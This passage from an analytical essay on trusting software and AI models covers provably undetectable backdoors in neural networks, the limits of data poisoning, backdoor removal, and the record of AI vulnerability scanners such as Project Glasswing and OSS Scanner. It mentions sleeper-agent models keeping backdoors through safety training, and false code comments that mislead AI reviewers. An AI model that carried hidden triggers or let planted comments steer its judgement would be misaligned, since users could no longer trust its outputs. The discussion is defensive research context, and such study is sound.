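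The theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a large language model this way, because these models have many layers and are far more complicated. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out that the secret key in the cosine construction gives its owner no special power, because someone without it can find changes to the input that work even better than the key.

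Later work covers more realistic networks. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024, but they used a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is too slow for practical use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers and got past three existing detectors most of the time. They proved that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. An inspector with the original could still see that the weights had been changed.

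For some deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee that holds however much computing power the inspector has. These networks must start with a fixed random layer, and their later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Anyone who has the secret can make very different inputs look almost the same to the model, which could help them get past a filter.

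In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the 2022 cosine construction with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. Passing a few tests is much weaker than the mathematical guarantee, but their work shows that someone could build such a backdoor without specialised cryptographic tools.

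The 2022 result also affects methods that check how a developer trained a model by replaying the training. A dishonest developer could follow the published procedure on the published data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who replayed the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

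### What poisoned data alone cannot hide

An outsider who can only poison a developer's training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't create a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to teach but impossible for a defender to learn.

If an attacker needs 500 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the attacker's model. The proof covers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with it.

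The defender needs examples of triggers, though, so they must already know the backdoor exists. The result is useful after an attack, when someone has recorded triggered prompts and wants to block new variations, but it doesn't help an inspector find a backdoor that nobody has used. It also doesn't apply to developers, who can set weights directly or choose the random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

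Users could also try to remove any backdoor. Training the model further on clean data is the obvious method, but an unreliable one, since Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that training a model to withstand disturbances to its activations removed backdoors more successfully, without knowledge of the trigger. But users who can't detect a backdoor can't easily tell whether they have removed it.

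In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present methods that, for some tasks, provably remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

One example is a program that adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and an attacker might have arranged for 37 + 45 to be one of them. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and runs the program on 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, which returns 57 and 25. The user then runs it on 57 + 25 and gets 82, the right answer, without ever entering 37 + 45. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

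This method works because the attacker can't predict which questions the user will ask, and a program that is right on most inputs can't be wrong on many of those questions. The user doesn't need access to the weights and only has to assume that the program is accurate on average, which they can test.

However, the true answers must have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved their results for tasks where the answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. A model that predicts a house's price mainly from its size and age might qualify. Nobody knows how to extend these results to summarising contracts, because there is no formula for combining summaries of random contracts into a summary of the user's contract.

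## AI-assisted code review and who can get it

Language models have become good at finding faults in source code, which is text, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's weights. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

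An AI reviewer, an AI system used to search code for faults, needs little help from its user. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. He wrote in May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, that "anyone with time and some experimental spirits" could now find security problems.

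People without the skill to find a fault usually can't judge a reported one either. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that many people who submit AI-generated reports can't answer maintainers' follow-up questions. He estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once.

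### How an AI review works

Current systems divide a review among many agents, each with its own instructions. Microsoft's system, which has the code name MDASH, uses more than 100, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). If someone had run a system like this on OpenSSL before the discovery of Heartbleed, the review might have gone as follows:

1. **Mapping.** The agents work out what each part of the program does and where data from strangers enters it. They mark the heartbeat code because it handles messages from anyone who connects.
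2. **Searching.** Each agent reads one area and follows the data from file to file. One notices that the heartbeat code relies on the length a message claims to have.
3. **Challenging.** A second agent tries to refute this suspicion, for example by looking for an earlier check on the length. It finds none.
4. **Reproducing.** A third agent builds the program and sends it a one-character message that claims to be 65,535 characters long. A memory-checking tool reports that the program has read past the end of the message.
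5. **Triage.** The system merges duplicate findings and rates their severity. In the more careful programmes, a person then repeats the test.
6. **Reporting.** The maintainers receive an explanation, the steps for reproducing the fault and usually a proposed fix.

The middle steps matter because a search alone produces too many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search raises 1,000 suspicions and 50 of them are real faults. The second agent dismisses 10% of the real faults and 90% of the false alarms, which leaves 45 real faults and 95 false alarms. The third agent then triggers 40 of the real faults and wrongly reports that it triggered two of the false alarms. About 95% of the final list is right, but the system has discarded ten real faults.

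A working reproduction also saves the maintainers time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said early AI reports were "appalling", but a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), he rates Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, as highly as those from people.

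Reproducing a reported flaw is less conclusive when the question is what the program should do. A tool can detect that a program read the wrong memory, but it can't determine whether the developers consider a behaviour acceptable.

Stenberg says AI reviewers can do things that older tools can't. They can notice when code doesn't do what the comment beside it describes or breaks the rules of a communication protocol, and they can examine code for kinds of computer that the developers can't test. But in Stenberg's experience, they had so far found only new instances of familiar kinds of error. These errors are mostly accidental, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AI reviewers find disguised backdoors.

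### Project Glasswing from May to November

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

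Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, which it could do because their source code was public. In one case, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate.

Outsiders can follow only this open-source part of the project. In the May figures below, the total reported and the number patched come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the rest come from Anthropic's announcement. The November figures come from the public dashboard where Anthropic tracks its findings (Anthropic, 2026).

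| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed candidates confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Of these, reported without human review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
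| Findings that maintainers patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

The number of candidates reached 26,153 by early September and passed 29,000 by 8 October, so the models were adding them faster towards the end. By November, people had reviewed only 17% of the total.

The 94.2% rate can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first and the rest may be less reliable. The rate also measures only whether a fault is real, and it includes duplicates and faults that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

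Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less accurate than its findings. In May, reviewers judged only 62.4% of the findings it had rated high or critical to be that severe.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many more faults than it has had the capacity to report to maintainers. By November, the outside security firms that do most of the reviewing had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after review. Duplicates account for some of the difference.

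Duplicate reports also took up maintainers' time. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. A month later, it counted only 3,225. The company said it had stopped counting some withdrawn findings and many that repeated its own earlier ones. If the two counts are comparable, about a third of the unreviewed reports should not have been counted.

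### Why one count has 217 fixes and another 629

On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which puts the number of fixes at 217 and calls this "a staggering failure". On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the number as 629. Both numbers come from Anthropic's update of 2 November, so the difference does not mean that maintainers fixed 412 more vulnerabilities in those three weeks.

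The 629 are reported vulnerabilities for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and treats the 217 as part of the 629.

The rest of the ledger supports this reading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides its 7,349 entries like this:

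| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

The last two rows add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported. About 412 findings Anthropic counts as patched must therefore still be in the row above "Fixed". Anthropic has not explained why. The ledger may be out of date, since Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company had not updated it between 22 May and about the start of September.

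VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. It found 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once a fix exists. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of how many faults maintainers have fixed, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the 412 that the ledger doesn't mark.

The percentage fixed depends even more on the total used than on whether 217 or 629 fixes are counted. VulnCheck divides its 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. Maintainers can't fix a fault that nobody has told them about, so it is fairer to count only the 5,087 reported findings, of which 629 (12%) had a fix. That is still low, though some of the unreviewed reports may be false alarms.

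Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic is describing its own product, while VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ends its assessment with an advertisement. Cornelißen also runs a small AI scanning service. Its 120 findings were all checked before being reported, and 80% of them now have fixes.

The ledger partly addresses the problem of having to trust Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that the company was refusing to release details and in effect saying "trust us". For each finding, the ledger gives a hash of a document that describes the fault. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the description. But the hash can't show that the fault is real, and the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records.

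### What happened at curl

Curl's maintainers publish unusually detailed accounts of the reports they receive. The program has 176,000 lines of code and more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Years of fuzzing and several paid audits had already removed many of its faults.

In 2025, many people sent curl whatever their AI tools produced, and so many of these reports were poor that Stenberg ended the project's cash rewards for vulnerabilities in January 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). AI tools were also finding real faults in curl during some of the same months. By May 2026, three specialised AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities.

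Stenberg accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview but never received access, and someone else ran the scan instead. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", but that AI tools in general were much better than any older code analysers.

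In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends open-source projects the findings of its strongest models without human review. In the launch material, Stenberg credits the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". Curl joined at the end of the month.

On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. It also contained 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers set aside. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45, shown here beside those from May:

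| Verdict | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

VulnCheck's assessment contains an earlier count, of six confirmed and 19 rejected out of 34, from before the team had finished.

The completely wrong report recommended replacing sound code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. An expert could see that this advice was wrong, but someone who relied on the reviewer because they couldn't read code might have made the program less safe by following it.

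Stenberg described the reports as high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Most of the faults were theoretical ones that no user had run into. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the faults still needed fixing. Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial.

### Why Anthropic's own test looked so much better

Before the launch, Anthropic had professional testers check 97 findings that an early version of OSS Scanner had made in 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Only 11% of the claims at curl were vulnerabilities.

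Much of the difference disappears when both sets of findings are judged by the same standard. In Anthropic's sample, 96 of 97 findings (99%) were real. At curl, 41 of 45 (91%) identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The scanner usually found a real problem in the code but was usually wrong about whether an attacker could exploit it.

The sample also contained only findings rated high or critical, while curl received none above medium. Minor faults are closer to the boundary between a vulnerability and a bug, and people disagree about where that boundary is. Curl's maintainers had recently raised their requirements for a vulnerability, so some of the 36 "ordinary bugs" might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The testers worked for Anthropic and would not have to fix anything they confirmed.

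Serious faults were also hard to find in Curl because other AI tools had already checked it. But wolfSSL, another project, had a similar experience. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL as saying that all but two of its 74 reports (97%) were valid and that five (7%) led to entries in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against. It expects more than 90% of OSS Scanner's findings to be valid. If "valid" includes ordinary bugs, the results at curl just about meet that expectation, but a maintainer who expected 45 vulnerabilities would feel misled.

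### The work of checking reports

Even a correct report takes maintainers time to review. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, curl's 45 reports would take about 22 to 45 hours, and the upper figure is more than a full working week for one person. The 3,225 unreviewed reports in Anthropic's November count would take about 1,600 to 3,200 hours.

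The number of reports and enquiries that OpenSSL's security team received each month rose from about nine to about 70 by August 2026, according to Poireault. In May, Linus Torvalds described the Linux kernel's private list for security reports as "almost entirely unmanageable", because many people had run the same AI tools on the code and reported the same faults. Ten people who run the same model may therefore inspect a program little better than one person would, while making ten times as much work for its maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report faults more slowly.

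GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) gives the steps:

1. One of Microsoft's AI models scanned the code.
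2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining fault by hand and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the evidence and the fix.

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 faults (56%), compared with 12% of the findings that Anthropic had reported. Fourteen of the fixes had reached an official release. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because all six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund. Microsoft also announced a new security model along with the results. The pilot is still fairly good evidence that careful checking gets more faults fixed, because the checking removed the false alarms and much of the maintainers' work.

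Checking by hand is slow, though. The researchers spent about two days on each project. At that pace, one such team would need about 1,360 working days, or more than five years, to cover the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported findings.

Companies that own the code they scan can patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanner for business customers, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

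### What a scan costs and which models can do it

Scanning services usually charge by the amount of text the model processes, so the price depends on the size of the program and the thoroughness of the search. Suppose a program is two million tokens long and the model's provider charges 10 dollars per million tokens, an invented price. Having the model read everything once would cost 20 dollars. If the agents read the code 100 times in total, as they follow data through it and check one another's reports of possible flaws, the scan would cost 2,000 dollars. A company could easily afford that, but an unpaid maintainer might have to pay it personally, and then repeat the scan after every major change.

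Being able to pay isn't enough to get access to the strongest models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get Mythos Preview, chosen because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic limited access because the model could also help attackers, and the company had no safeguards strong enough to prevent that.

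Since August, Claude Security's business customers have been able to scan their code with the newer Mythos 5. They receive a list of findings and suggested fixes but can't give the model their own instructions. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic bills these scans as ordinary usage. OpenAI also restricts its most capable security tools to users it has vetted.

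These restrictions limit independent checking. Anyone may read open-source code, but using the best available AI model to review it requires approval from the company that owns the model.

The gap between restricted and public models may be small for most purposes. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced faults in curl than earlier tools had. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

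People can also download some of the tools. GitHub has published the agent it used to find 24 vulnerabilities in Android apps, and *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) explains how to run it on one's own app. The agent organises the work but needs a language model to read the code. Someone who used an open-weight model would not need any company's permission, and no company could withdraw their access.

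It is less certain how many vulnerabilities an open-weight model would find, because the results from Glasswing, OSS Scanner and Microsoft's pilot all come from companies' own models. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems in general performance in July 2026, so the best open-weight models can probably find many ordinary vulnerabilities. Few volunteers own the hardware needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most would have to pay to rent it.

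### Which projects get free help

OSS Scanner is free for projects that meet Anthropic's criteria (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). The service accepts established projects with "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security", and Anthropic considers, among other things, a project's age, how often its code changes and how many people use it. New projects typically don't qualify. Only a project's core maintainers can apply, and they must supply a file that lets Anthropic's machines build the program.

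Anthropic also designed the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious vulnerabilities. This makes sense because a project that can't deal with ten verified reports would not benefit from 50 unverified ones. But it means the best-staffed projects get help fastest. Two days after the launch, the public list of participants had nine projects, including the software behind Bitcoin and the encryption library that Firefox uses.

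Cornelißen objects that a library that many other projects depend on, maintained by two people after work, has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time to review the findings. The terms of service make participants responsible for checking every report and proposed fix, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. Volunteers therefore take over the quality control that Anthropic couldn't keep up with, though joining is voluntary and some maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

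Other organisations started at least five programmes within about two months in 2026 to help open-source projects cope with AI-generated reports. The programmes include the Linux Foundation's Akrites and the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance. Some serve particular groups. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell focuses on the software that Red Hat's business customers use, and another programme comes from a forum for the financial sector. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a central service for receiving and coordinating vulnerability reports.

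Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work. The credits pay for use of its models, so they mainly help projects that already have people to run the models, as TNW observes.

### Ordinary users who want to check a program

Most of this help is for people who can change the code. Staff at the clinic that uses an open-source program to book appointments can't enrol the program in OSS Scanner because they don't maintain it, and a small booking program might not qualify anyway. Anthropic first offered Claude Security to large business customers and planned to offer it to smaller subscribers later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*.

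The clinic could still pay for a scan with a public model or ask someone to run a free agent. If the scan reported 20 vulnerabilities and the proportions were the same as at curl in November, about two would be real, 16 would be ordinary bugs and two wouldn't be faults. A program that fewer people had tested might well have more serious faults. Either way, the staff couldn't tell which findings mattered.

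They could forward all 20 to the developer, who might be a volunteer with a full-time job. The developer would then have to triage them with little technical help from the clinic. It would be more useful to pay a programmer for a few hours to reproduce the worst findings first. That would cost much less than hiring someone to search the whole program, so AI makes expert scrutiny cheaper for the clinic, but the clinic still needs an expert.

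Users may benefit more from scans that other people run. Anyone can see which projects have joined OSS Scanner, and curl goes further by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. Its maintainers posted all 45 of Anthropic's claims and invited outsiders to comment on their verdicts. A user who can't judge the code can at least see that someone examined it recently and that the maintainers responded.

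Few projects are this open about their reports. OSS Scanner's terms normally require participants to keep a report confidential until they have fixed the fault. The usual 90-day limit before publication starts only if Anthropic later confirms the finding by hand. A maintainer can therefore leave a correct report unread indefinitely, while the clinic keeps using the program without knowing about the fault. A scan that reports no faults is harder for the clinic to interpret, because it has to decide how far to trust the AI reviewer.

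## What must be trusted when an AI does the checking

An AI reviewer can give the clinic a list of faults or report that it found none, and the clinic can check only the list. If the reviewer claims that a certain message crashes the booking program, a programmer can send the message and see whether it does. This works even if the company that made the reviewer is dishonest. A worried user would rather hear that there are no faults, but that report gives the programmer no specific claim to test.

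Reproducing a reported fault doesn't show how serious it is. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), a security company's account of testing an OpenAI model, describes a crash in the compression library zlib. The crash was real, but ordinary use would not have caused it.

### How often AI reviewers miss known faults

Researchers can measure how reliable a report of no faults is by giving the reviewer code with a confirmed fault. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this at Airbnb, using vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers had found in its code. In one test, AI reviewers examined the 40 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. In the other, they searched 49 versions of the code from just before a fix. The reviewers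 weren't told whether the code contained a vulnerability.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also judged all the findings, including its own.

When a model missed the vulnerability in a code change, it usually reported nothing. This happened in 74% of the misses for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 90% for Opus 4.7. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 didn't open any files to see how the change fitted into the program. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting, that looked harmless on their own.

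The reviewers' instructions probably contributed. They told the models to leave out findings they were less than 70% confident about, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. An empty report could therefore mean that a model searched thoroughly and found nothing, barely looked, or noticed something suspicious and left it out. A user can't tell which without a record of what the model did.

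A long list of faults can be just as misleading about what remains. In the searches of existing code, Sonnet 4.6 reported an average of five other problems in each of the nine cases where it missed the known vulnerability. Many of these may have been real, but fixing them all would have left the known vulnerability in place.

*Revelio* (2026) compared a specialised AI tool with three general coding agents on 100 codebases. The tool found 175 memory-related vulnerabilities, 122 of which all three agents missed. However, it found only 69% of known vulnerabilities. At that rate, if there were a 10% chance that code contained one such vulnerability, a report of no faults would lower it to about 3%. Stronger models released since these tests probably miss less, but users still need to know how much they miss.

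### Planted backdoors and misleading comments

Someone who distrusts the developer also needs to know how well AI reviewers find deliberate backdoors. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) lists real backdoors in source code and releases, including XZ Utils and the programming language PHP, and attributes their discovery to manual inspection and chance. The clearest measurements of AI reviewers come from tests on binaries, which are harder to read than source code.

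In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to several open-source network programs and compiled them. AI agents received only the binaries and standard tools for analysing them. In most tasks, they had to give the exact location of the function containing the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of tasks. On clean binaries, the models raised false alarms 28% of the time.

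A later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows some improvement in false alarms. A version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% and wrongly flagged 17% of clean binaries. The ranking doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

These backdoors were not well hidden. One, in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, ran any command that arrived in a certain part of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but concluded that this was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. The model correctly identified what the function did but misjudged why it was there, so the same mistake is possible with source code. An attacker who disguises a backdoor as an ordinary feature is relying on this kind of misjudgement.

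Source code also contains comments, which the compiler ignores but an AI reviewer reads. *ALIBI* (2026) explains that a false comment can therefore mislead the reviewer about whether the code is safe. Removing comments before the review would help, but would also remove the honest explanations.

Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt malicious software to get past public AI models. This weakens one advantage of public inspection, which is that an attacker can't know who will read the code. An attacker can guess which models users will check it with and test the software against those models first.

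### Schneier's objection

In June 2026, Schneier complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'", and he also questioned its results. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" because maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and he rejected the popular belief that the model was better than others at finding them. A commenter on his blog replied that without the unreleased details, Schneier couldn't know that the belief was false either.

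Anthropic's public ledger has since made its findings easier to check, but it can't list the vulnerabilities that a model missed. If Anthropic scanned a program and reported nothing, users would need to know which version the model read, how much of it, and how often the model misses faults in similar code. They would depend on Anthropic for most of this information.

With open-source software, outsiders who have access to the model can estimate its miss rate by giving it old versions of programs that contain vulnerabilities the developers have since fixed. To keep the model from remembering or looking up the answers, they can choose vulnerabilities that became public after its release and turn off web search, as *Revelio* did in one of its tests. This works for accidental faults, but there are far fewer known backdoors to test with.

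### Using reviewers from rival makers

Users can also depend less on any one AI company by running several companies' models on the same code. If an American company had trained its model to overlook an American government backdoor, a Chinese competitor would have no obvious reason to do the same. If one model shows how to trigger a backdoor, that is enough to establish that the backdoor exists, even if the others report nothing.

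Combining models also finds more accidental faults. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers told the models which files to examine. Four runs of the best model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one run of each of the four best models found 68 on average. Twelve runs divided among three cheaper models found 70 and cost $66 instead of $128.

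The gains are small because the models tend to miss the same faults. In the version of the test that gave the models a summary of the code first, each model missed between 30 and 57 of the 95 vulnerabilities after four runs. If all the vulnerabilities had been equally hard to find and the models' misses had been independent, the chance of all ten models missing a particular one would have been about 0.03%, and together they would almost certainly have found all 95. Instead, all ten missed the same 11, nine of which were in C programs.

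Half of the models came from OpenAI, so ten models from ten companies might have overlapped less. But all 95 vulnerabilities had first been found by an AI tool. The test therefore left out any faults that no AI system can find, which are the ones a user has most reason to worry about.

The Airbnb tests show how different models can complement each other. In three cases, GPT-5.5 reported nothing after opening a file that used a well-known unsafe function, whereas Sonnet 4.6 reliably recognised the function. In another, both models noticed a strange piece of code. Sonnet 4.6 described its style as unconventional, but GPT-5.5 worked out that the code let anyone perform an operation reserved for authorised users.

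Each extra reviewer also adds false alarms. If four reviewers each wrongly flag 17% of clean programs, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a clean program about 53% of the time.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Formal verification can give users something to rerun even when there is no fault to demonstrate. It means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. For example, a programmer might write this function to return the larger of two whole numbers:

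`larger(a, b): if a < b then return b, else return a`

The specification could require three things for every *a* and *b*:

1. The result is at least *a*.
2. The result is at least *b*.
3. The result is either *a* or *b*.

Testing can't cover every possibility, because two 64-bit numbers have 2<sup>128</sup> possible combinations. A proof needs only two cases:

- **If *a* is less than *b*,** the function returns *b*. This is greater than *a*, at least *b*, and one of the two numbers.
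- **If *a* is not less than *b*,** the function returns *a*. This is at least *a*, at least *b*, and one of the two numbers.

Every pair of numbers belongs to one of these cases, so the function always meets the specification.

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), can check such reasoning. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. One rule might be that "A" and "if A, then B" together imply "B". If the author leaves out the second case or invents a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

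The kernel can be small because it only checks the proof and doesn't have to find it, which is the hard part. Because it checks only the steps, the proof's author can be an expert, someone dishonest or an AI model. Users still have to trust a kernel, but they can choose which one. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in different programming languages, and anyone can write another. Checking a proof with all of them protects users if only one has a bug.

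Users also need to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem, which Lean appeared to accept. Lean's logical rules and its compiled code gave different results for the same operation on a piece of text, creating a contradiction from which anything could be proved. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof included an instruction to trust Lean's compiler. Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions would have shown this. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

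### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating system core that controls what other programs may do. The original proof, completed by 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work per line of C (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

The seL4 project has since extended its proofs down to the binary, so users don't have to trust the compiler to translate the source code correctly. In 2026, the project announced a proof that seL4 stops programs on 64-bit Arm processors from learning information without authorisation.

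AI models have begun to do this kind of work. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a mathematical framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving a single result in Iris can take an expert days. The researchers gave the model one result at a time and let it try up to 30 times, returning the proof assistant's error messages after each failure. Without expert help, it proved all 4,257 results in Iris's core and another 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Earlier systems typically proved 12% to 48% of the results in their tests.

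People had already proved and published the results in Iris, so the model may have seen some of those proofs during training. This doesn't make its own proofs less valid, but proving new software correct may be harder. Another AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*.

AI agents can also write a program and its proof together. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Yoichi Hirai describes agents that write machine instructions directly and prove them correct in Lean. One routine adds two 256-bit numbers in 30 instructions. Its specification essentially requires the result to be *a* + *b*, and the proof takes 20 lines. The agents produce the routine without a compiler, so a compiler backdoor like Thompson's could not alter it.

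### The case for AI-assisted proof

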